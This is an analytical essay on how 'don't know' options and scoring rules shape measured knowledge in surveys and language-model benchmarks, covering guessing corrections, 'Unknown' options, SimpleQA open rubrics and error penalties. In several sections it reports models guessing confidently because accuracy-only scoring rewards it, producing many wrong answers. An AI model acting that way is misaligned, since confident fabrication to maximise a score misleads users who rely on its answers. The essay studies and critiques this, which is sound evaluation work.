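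Roughly 3% of people who know a fact choose "don't know" anyway, according to *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, the appendix to a paper on correcting quiz scores for guessing, which cites studies by Luskin and Bullock, Sturgis and colleagues, and others. This is far too few to support Mondak's view that the option seriously distorts measures of knowledge.

Abstainers may even know less than people who answer wrongly. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model that estimates each person's overall knowledge from all of their responses and allows "don't know" to fall anywhere on the scale. "Don't know" came below both correct and incorrect answers, though it should have come between them if abstainers had partial knowledge. This held for people with high and low scores on each of the five main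 personality traits, which contradicts Mondak's claim that the meaning of "don't know" depends heavily on who says it.

The result makes sense because a person who names the wrong judge as head of a court knows some judges' names, while someone who has never followed the courts may not know any. A score that ranks abstentions above errors, like Artificial Analysis's Net Score for language models, should therefore not be read as a pure measure of knowledge. An abstention is preferable because it doesn't mislead anyone, even if the abstainer knows less.

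The share of people who answer "don't know" to a question also helps predict how confident the other respondents are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, compared 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The "don't know" share explained about half of the variation between questions in the other respondents' confidence. It explained more among similar questions, including over 90% in a set that asked for opinions of two recent presidents and ten candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination.

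Graham explains this with a threshold model, in which people answer if their confidence is above some level and otherwise say "don't know". On an obscure subject everyone's confidence is lower, so more people fall below the threshold and those above it are less sure. A survey loses this information when almost nobody can decline to answer, as Elkjær and Wlezien point out about online panels.

People sometimes answer for reasons other than confidence. On political facts, Democrats and Republicans often give the answer that makes their own party look good. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) paid people small amounts for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments shrank the gap between the two parties' answers by about 80%. Many of the original answers therefore did not reflect what people believed, and some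 people needed an incentive to say "don't know" as well as the option.

Some researchers still ask people to guess. Pew Research Center told people taking its science quizzes to give their best guess and offered no explicit "don't know" option, although they could skip questions. It warns that this may affect its estimates of public knowledge, and cites an analysis suggesting that instructions which discourage guessing may give a more valid measure. Such a quiz can still rank people reasonably well, since those who know more will usually score higher, but it is less suitable for estimating what share of the public knows a particular fact.

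### Two errors to trade off

The experiments on opinions and those on facts gave different results, probably because people can work out an opinion more easily than a fact. Someone who has never thought about a particular minimum wage can use their views on low pay and small businesses to reach a sincere answer in a few seconds, but they can't use their values to work out which party controls a legislature if they never learned it. An abstention is therefore more likely to hide an opinion the person could have formed on the spot than a fact they could have worked out.

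The distinction between opinion and factual questions isn't sharp. Thinking about the estate tax may not help a person form an opinion if they don't know what the tax is, and some factual questions can be answered by inference. For example, a person who answers "don't know" to a long multiplication may simply not have wanted to work it out.

Any response format trades off two errors: answering without knowledge (or without an opinion, on an attitude question) and staying silent despite knowing the answer. Removing the "don't know" option reduces the second error and increases the first. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 73% of would-be abstainers in the low-information group answered at random when they couldn't decline, compared with 4% in the high-information group. Multiplying these percentages by the share of each group that declines gives the following rough figures for both errors per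 100 responses.

| Group | "Don't know" when offered | Random answers avoided | Real preferences lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low information | 22.5 | 16 | 6 |
| High information | 10.7 | under 1 | 10 |
| Everyone | 15 | 6 | 9 |

For well-informed people, the option does almost nothing except lose data, as Krosnick warned. For poorly informed people, it removes nearly three random answers for every real preference it loses. These figures depend on the same assumptions as the 37% estimate and are at least as uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large. This difference helps explain how studies of the same option could reach opposite conclusions, because the result depends on how much respondents know about the subject.

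On a factual quiz, the case for offering "don't know" is stronger. Suppose 50 people in 100 know the answer to a question with four choices. If 3% of those who know would decline to answer, offering "don't know" loses one or two correct answers. Without the option, the other 50 have to guess, and about 12 of them are right by luck and 38 wrong. Some of them would guess even with the option, but it would only need to prevent a handful of those 50 unfounded answers to be worthwhile.

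Tests of factual recall in language models resemble these quizzes more than they resemble opinion polls, which is a reason to expect a "don't know" option to hide little knowledge there. But the 3% figure can't be assumed to apply to models, because it describes people in surveys, and a developer could train a model to decline far more often than people do. A question that the model could answer by reasoning is also closer to the arithmetic example than to a fact it never learned.

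A tester who looks only at hallucination rates could miss this kind of silence or even reward it. Model A in the invented example had a rate over misses of 90%. If it had abstained on 20 of the 60 questions it got right, it would have given users just as many false answers and been less useful to them. Its rate over all questions would still be 36%, and its rate over attempts would rise from 37.5% to 47%. But its rate over misses would fall to 60%, because the 20 withheld answers would count as misses on which it had properly abstained.

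## Multiple-choice tests with an added "Unknown" option

Many standard tests of language models are multiple-choice exams with no way to decline, so the score mixes answers the model knew with answers it guessed. Suppose a model knows a share $K$ of the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

$$S = K + \frac{1-K}{4}$$

If $K$ is 60%, the model scores 70%, because the 40 questions in 100 that it couldn't answer produce 30 errors and 10 correct answers. The score doesn't depend on how many of those 40 the model would have declined if it could.

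### Correcting for guessing

The correction for guessing on political quizzes also estimates how much a model knew, if all its errors come from blind guesses. With $k$ options, $W$ wrong answers imply about $W/(k-1)$ lucky ones, and subtracting these from the $R$ right answers gives

$$\text{number known} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

In the example, this is 70 − 30/3 = 60. On true/false questions, it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a score of 80% means the model answered 60% of the questions without guessing.

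The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to apply the same correction, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. This rule still favored students who were willing to guess once they could rule out an option. The College Board, which runs the exam, dropped the deduction in 2016 to encourage students to answer every question.

Removing the answer options gives a rough check on the formula. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Mean accuracy was 66% with the options and 51% without them. Correcting 66% for guessing gives about 55%, so blind guesses could account for most of the drop. The best score fell from 91% to 77%, but correcting 91% for guessing only lowers it to 88%, so blind guesses explain much less of that drop.

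The options probably help strong models in other ways, such as letting them check a calculation against the list. They may also trigger recall of a question from the training data. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a test of twelve models on medical questions, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the four answer choices alone. Small models lost more accuracy than the leading ones when the choices were removed.

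### How tempting the wrong options are

The correction for guessing also treats all wrong options as equally tempting. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested how much the choice of wrong options matters in a survey of about 2,000 Americans with six questions, mostly about the Supreme Court. For each question, they randomly gave people an open-ended version or a closed version with three or five options, in which the wrong options were either easy or hard to reject.

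For the question about the chief justice, John Roberts, the difficult options were other men who had served on the court, such as William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia. The easy options were names few people would connect with the job, such as Homer Stille Cummings. Every closed version also offered "don't know".

Difficult options lowered the share of correct answers by 24 percentage points compared with easy ones. For example, 74% of people correctly answered that three women served on the court when the wrong options came from 0, 8, 9 and 12, but only 28% did when the wrong options were 1, 2, 4 and 5. The share of correct answers was 35 points higher for closed questions with three easy options than for open-ended questions, but only 6 points higher for closed questions with five difficult options. This 29-point difference between the two kinds of closed question was larger than the average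 difference between closed and open-ended questions, which was 21 points.

Bullock and Rader also tested five options instead of three on another six questions, and the share of correct answers fell by 12 percentage points. If everyone had guessed blindly, it would have fallen by about 13 points, because the chance of a lucky guess drops from 33% to 20%. Many respondents knew the answer or chose "don't know", so blind guessing alone should have produced a smaller drop. The extra options must also have attracted people who would otherwise have picked the right answer, perhaps partly through satisficing.

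Language models are also sensitive to plausible wrong options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took groups of five reading-comprehension questions about the same passage and pooled their options into one list of 20. The strongest of 11 models lost 3 points of accuracy compared with ordinary multiple choice, and the two with the largest drops lost 24. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, every model did at least as well as on the original test, so the length of the list did not cause the losses.

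A forced-choice error rate thus depends on how well the test's author wrote the wrong answers, as well as on what the model knows.

### Adding "Unknown"

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding an option to decline creates a new problem they call "Abstention Inflation". They tested three lightweight commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with and without an "Unknown" option. They warn that these models, which a partner company hosted, performed very differently from the public versions.

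Two of the tests, FLD and FOLIO, use true/false questions about whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts. FLD's facts are artificial and its proofs take up to 20 steps, while FOLIO uses ordinary language and shorter proofs. The other four tests are multiple choice and cover school science (ARC), medicine (MedQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and logical reasoning (LogiQA). Each test had 500 questions, all with a definite answer.

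On the true/false questions, adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

A model that stops guessing loses the answers it would have guessed correctly, so the large drop in the true/false score is not necessarily a loss of knowledge. The third column of the table below shows the scores without "Unknown" after correcting for guessing.

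| Model and test | Correct, no "Unknown" | Corrected for guessing | Correct, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
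| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

In every row, the corrected score is within four points of the score with "Unknown". Accuracy therefore fell about as much as one would expect if the models had been guessing at random on the questions they couldn't work out and stopped once "Unknown" was an option. Wrong answers also fell, from about 21% of questions to 6%.

The models sometimes chose "Unknown" on questions they could have answered. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and made it pick true or false instead. It was right 66% of the time. If the model knew a share $\alpha$ of these answers and guessed the rest, then $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2 = 0.66$, so $\alpha$ is about 32%.

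Ling and colleagues call 32% a lower bound, but it may be too high for the first attempt. The follow-up prompt gave the model a second try, an instruction to pay more attention, and a hint that the question could be reasoned out. The averages from the original runs give a lower figure. With "Unknown" available, models chose it on 34.5 questions in 100 and gave 19.8 fewer correct answers. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, about 57% of the answers that "Unknown" replaced had been correct. By the same formula, the models could have answered only about 15% of those questions without guessing.

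One FLD question shows how adding an "Unknown" option can turn a correct answer into an abstention. GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts. Without the option, it found a five-step proof and correctly answered "True". With the option, it found no single fact that stated the step it needed, stopped trying to derive that step, and answered "Unknown".

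### What the models meant by "Unknown"

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with other labels. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference. The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" worked almost as well, changing the rate at which models chose the third option by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions, and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

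A simpler explanation is that models could have inferred from the prompt that "Triangular" meant "undetermined". When the researchers added the third option, they also changed the question to ask whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" ("uncertain" in FOLIO), and they kept that wording when they renamed the option "Triangular". A cleaner test would have kept the true/false question and added only the unrelated word as the third option.

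The wording also affects what "Unknown" means. In these tests, it means that the facts don't settle the question, not that the model can't work out the answer. When asked to explain their choice, the models said the question was objectively unanswerable, rather than too difficult for them, in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues read this as a failure of self-knowledge, but the prompt had also told the models that "Unknown" meant the question was unanswerable. Choosing "Unknown" on a question that has an answer is arguably a false statement about the question rather than an abstention.

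The word test shows that a grader can't assume an "Unknown" answer reports doubt, but the choice may still be related to doubt. The models picked "Unknown" for 85.1% of questions that the given facts didn't settle, compared with 34.5% of answerable ones. They also picked it more often when the proof was longer, although the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. In early experiments on medical questions, *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025) also found a positive link between measured uncertainty and abstention.

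Ling and colleagues attribute much of the effect to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It raised the use of "Unknown" in the two smaller Gemma 4 models they tested but made little difference in the two larger ones, so results from small models may not apply to the strongest models.

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option without mentioning it in the question, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any test. On LogiQA, GPT-5.4-nano got about 44% of the questions wrong and chose "Unknown" on fewer than 6%, so its hallucination rate over misses (questions not answered correctly) was about 89%. On FLD, the same model's rate was about 10%, or 100% if the grader counts "Unknown" as a wrong answer. The two tests differ in subject, number of options and wording, so the experiment can't show which of these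 caused the difference in rates.

### "None of the above"

Test writers can also offer "none of the above", which is a stronger claim than "I don't know". Someone who can't decide between two plausible options has good reason to say "I don't know" but no reason to say that both are wrong. Questions with this option measure whether a model detects that the right answer is missing.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models questions from MMLU. Mean accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 20.6%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option. In an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average exam scores also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "none of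 the above" was correct.

Performance dropped less on mathematics questions than on most others, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it isn't among the options. It has to judge each option in a business ethics question on its merits, and the best of three poor options can still look acceptable.

Some apparent errors may be faults in the questions. If a question asks for the best treatment and the best one is missing, the second best may be a reasonable answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 medical questions with "none of the other answers" and kept only 68 of them after a clinician checked the results. Tam and colleagues mostly relied on GPT-4o to select suitable questions, and its judgments matched human judgment on 72.4% of a sample.

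Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more readily, but it can also lower accuracy when another answer is correct. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples with this option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where the option was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong.

Eltahir and colleagues measured both kinds of error by deleting the right answers to two of every five reading questions. In one version, the model matched the questions to a pooled list of options, and the instructions allowed it to answer "none". In the other, each question was ordinary multiple choice, with "none of these" as one of the options.

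| Model | Answered with no right option: pooled | Answered with no right option: "none" printed | Declined an answerable question: pooled | Declined an answerable question: "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

Printing "none" as an option reduced unfounded answers for all 11 models and increased unnecessary abstentions for 10 of them. It also changed the gaps between models. In the pooled version, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were equally accurate on the answerable questions, but their rates of unfounded answers differed by 42 points. With "none" printed, they differed by 12 points. Pooling also made the task harder in other ways, so the printed option may not fully account for these differences.

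A single test of this kind can establish little, as the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, show. When "none" was the correct answer, the model chose it 62% of the time in Eltahir and colleagues' printed version, 41% of the time in Tam and colleagues' test, and only 3.2% of the time in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which used factual questions with well-known names among the wrong options.

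Abstain-QA, a 2025 benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues, includes an option to abstain in every question. It mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so it can detect both failures to abstain and unnecessary abstentions. Even GPT-4 had trouble abstaining when it should have, although stricter instructions and step-by-step reasoning helped.

### Scoring the whole distribution

All of these tests score only the option that the model picks. A language model also assigns a probability to every option, and two models that pick the same answer can differ in how they spread the rest. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all of these probabilities. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ the total for the wrong ones and $p_{idk}$ the probability of "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness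 Score is

$$\text{DCS} = (p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{idk})$$

A model scores −1 if it puts all its probability on a wrong answer, 1 if it puts it all on the right one, and 0 if it puts it all on "I don't know". In Burns's example, two models each give the correct option, C, a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", so its score is (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", so its score is (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116. Both would get full marks for ordinary accuracy, because C is the most likely choice for each.

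Burns rescored 12 existing benchmarks this way for six models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. On six of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 67.8%. Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

That conclusion is too strong, because the score depends on the number of options. A model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly over $k$ options and "I don't know" gets

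$$-\frac{k(k-2)}{(k+1)^2}$$

The ignorant model's score is 0 with two options, −0.32 with four and −0.66 with ten. DialoGPT-Medium, the weakest model on average, scored −0.34 on MMLU, which has four options, and −0.62 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. On COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which have two, no model scored below −0.001. Burns's full formula lets the tester change the weight of wrong answers. Multiplying $P_W$ by $1/(k-1)$, as in the exam correction, would give the ignorant model a score of 0 for any number of options.

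The score can also reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two options. If it reports 70% and 30%, it gets 0.4 when it is right and −0.4 when it is wrong, an average of 0.16. If it instead reports 100% for that option, it averages 0.4. Burns accepts that the score doesn't reward accurate probabilities and says it is meant to reward trustworthy behavior instead. But a model that overstates its confidence isn't obviously more trustworthy.

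The rescoring also produced a result like that of Ling and colleagues. With "I don't know" among the choices, Llama 3.2 3B scored exactly 0% on COPA, and Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 0% on PIQA. Burns suggests that the models failed to understand the format. A model choosing between the two original options would almost certainly get some questions right, even by guessing, so "I don't know" must have been the most likely response to nearly every question.

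## SimpleQA: the same questions with the scoring rule stated or left out

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented it as a test of how well models answer such questions. Models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so a blind guess is almost never right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. They wanted the test to show whether models "know what they know", and their ideal model would skip any question it wasn't confident about. However, developers often report only the share of correct answers.

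SimpleQA questions don't include the rule for scoring responses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the questions as written, then again with a scoring rule in the prompt. They call a question that includes its scoring rule an open rubric.

The scoring rule greatly changed the results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. With no rule, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and told the model to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and "misses" again means questions not answered correctly.

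| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong out of attempts | Wrong out of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini, only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% | 98% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% | 97% |
| o4-mini, only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% | over 99% |

GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by 61.7 points, while its correct answers rose by 5.8 and its wrong answers by about 56, so about 9% of the added guesses were right. The true share is higher if the new prompt also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Of the answers GPT-5-mini had given without a rule, 43% were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on the questions it was least able to answer. In the experiment by Sturgis and colleagues, people's best guesses after "don't know" were no better than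 chance. GPT-5-mini's guesses did beat chance, but not by enough to be useful.

Stating the scoring rule barely changed the older o4-mini's results, because it was already answering nearly every question. Without the rule, o4-mini led GPT-5-mini in accuracy by 4.6 points, but when the rule was stated and both models guessed, GPT-5-mini led by 1.6. The original gap therefore came from o4-mini's willingness to guess rather than from greater knowledge.

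OpenAI had published different figures for the same quiz in September 2025. Its announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives "gpt-5-thinking-mini" 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstained, against 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. Those numbers came from OpenAI's report on GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, and left the settings at their defaults. The settings may explain the difference, though neither publication says so. The abstention rate of what is apparently the same model differed by 11 points between two runs that were both meant to be ordinary.

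### When a guess pays

A test that counts only correct answers never rewards abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. For each possible answer $r$, let $p_r$ be the probability that it is right, given everything the model has to go on. Giving answer $r$ earns $p_r$ points on average, and abstaining earns 0. At least one of the possible answers is right, so the probabilities add up to at least 1. If there are $n$ possible answers, the best of them must satisfy

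$$\max_r p_r \ge \frac{1}{n} > 0$$

Guessing a stranger's birthday scores better on average than answering "I don't know", because any date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores zero. The same is true with access to a search engine whenever the search fails.

An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero only when

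$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The old SAT's quarter-point deduction gives 20%, the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's added guesses were right so rarely that abstaining would have scored better under any penalty above about a tenth of a point.

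A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of punishing errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. Answering is then better than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being right is greater than $t$, so the reward $t = L/(1+L)$ gives the same threshold as the penalty $L$. The two scores differ only in scale, since subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t) = -L$ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used rewards in their main experiment because they are easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it is best to answer only when more than 75% sure. A small comparison with penalties suggested that models performed about the same.

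Exams for people have long used such rules, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rule before they start. Most earlier research on models applied the penalty only when scoring, so the model could not take it into account. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that no single model can then be best at every penalty unless it is always right, because the best amount of guessing depends on a penalty the model hasn't seen. With the penalty in the prompt, a single model could adjust how much it guesses and be best at every penalty.

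### Four models and a consistency check

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper tested whether stating the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The check catches made-up answers when they differ each time, but it misses errors that the model repeats.

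In February 2026 the researchers ran all of SimpleQA on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. The instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5. The table gives average points per question. With no penalty, the score is the share of correct answers.

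| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
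| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check and miss a large fall in errors. Calculated from the difference between the first two columns, errors fell from 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

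With the error penalty at zero, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two responses and never abstained. This raised accuracy by one or two points. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can avoid being marked down for abstentions by switching them off when a prompt asks for guesses, but not that a method which makes models abstain can avoid lowering accuracy.

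Stating the rule also changed the models' ranking. When the prompt didn't mention the penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, followed by GPT-5 and then Grok 4. When the prompt did mention it, the order reversed. Opus 4.5 had already been abstaining on about a third of the questions, so it had less to gain from a warning about errors than Grok 4, which had been answering about 96% of them. Opus 4.5 gained the most from being told to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which cut its gap to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4. Roughly a quarter of its extra guesses must have been right, far more than GPT-5-mini's 9%, so it had been abstaining on a fair number of questions it could answer correctly.

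Stating the penalty reduced guessing, but a consistency check, which asks the question twice, worked at least as well. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, while the consistency check raised it to 0.28 without mentioning the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern, and the two methods worked about equally well for the other two models.

The models scored much lower at higher penalties. When a question didn't state the scoring rule, the penalty couldn't affect the answers, so the researchers collected those answers once and rescored them for each penalty. The scores at penalties of 3 and 9 can therefore be calculated from the previous table. Because the published figures are rounded, the results could be off by about 0.03 at a penalty of 3 and 0.1 at a penalty of 9.

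| Rule unstated | Penalty 3, no check | Penalty 3, with check | Penalty 9, no check | Penalty 9, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 | 0.34 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 | 0.00 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 | −0.09 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.26 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0. That is higher than any of the four models scored without the check at either penalty, and higher than any of them scored with the check at a penalty of 9.

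Kalai and colleagues report that, without the check, all four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even when the prompt stated the rule. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's attempted answers were wrong, although the rule gave it good reason to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, though not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

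### Whether benchmarks are to blame

Kalai and colleagues use the argument about guessing to explain why hallucinations have persisted. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training methods and model versions. If the benchmarks count only correct answers, a change that makes a model abstain when it is uncertain will often make the model look worse.

To see how common this kind of scoring is, the researchers reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards as of mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. SWE-bench scores a software fix that doesn't work the same as an admission that the model couldn't find one.

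The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than hallucinating. A "fair" reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a grader could easily give "I don't know" the lower score.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This isn't a hallucination rate, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

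The *Nature* paper also explains where hallucinations come from. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model whose probabilities match that text well must produce errors at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can tell a true one from a false one without having seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the text repeats them often. Hallucinations are not inevitable in a finished product, since later training can teach a model to abstain.

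The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy when only correct answers count, and the review shows that most prominent benchmarks did count only those. It is less certain that this is why models guess. GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy because it abstained more, but OpenAI still released it. This fits the theory poorly, since the pressure from accuracy scores evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the release.

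The evidence that rewards during training affect abstention is stronger. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3 models with a reward based on checking their output against retrieved documents. The models learned to say "I don't know" when they lacked the knowledge, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a quiz about mostly obscure facts, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. They did not get worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions. This supports the idea that models guess because training rewards guessing, but the experiment changed the reward directly, so it can't show how much public leaderboards influence the rewards companies choose.

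The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 preprint, objects that the idea isn't new. OpenAI's announcement concedes that penalties for wrong answers aren't new, but says its real proposal is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Burns finds the case against accuracy scoring "compelling" but would go further and score the probabilities a model gives to all possible responses.

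### Do models respond to the size of the stakes?

An open rubric is useful only if models can act on it. GPT-5-mini's switch from abstaining to guessing is the strongest result in favor of open rubrics, but it is weaker evidence that models can do this than it looks. Kalai and colleagues word the accuracy rule as "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)", and a model could obey the instruction in parentheses without considering the scoring. Their example for a penalty of 1 similarly tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct.

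Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran a test without this advice. They asked GPT-5 mini the 14,267 questions in PopQA and announced the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", but left the model to work out the threshold. If these are worth $\alpha$, $-\beta$ and $\gamma$ points, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The table compares this threshold with what the model did. The attempt rates marked "about" follow from other figures in the paper.

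| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer only if surer than | Attempted | Wrong out of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | no points mentioned | 50% | 85% | 49% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 69% | 42% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 45% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 43% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | about 43% | 29% |

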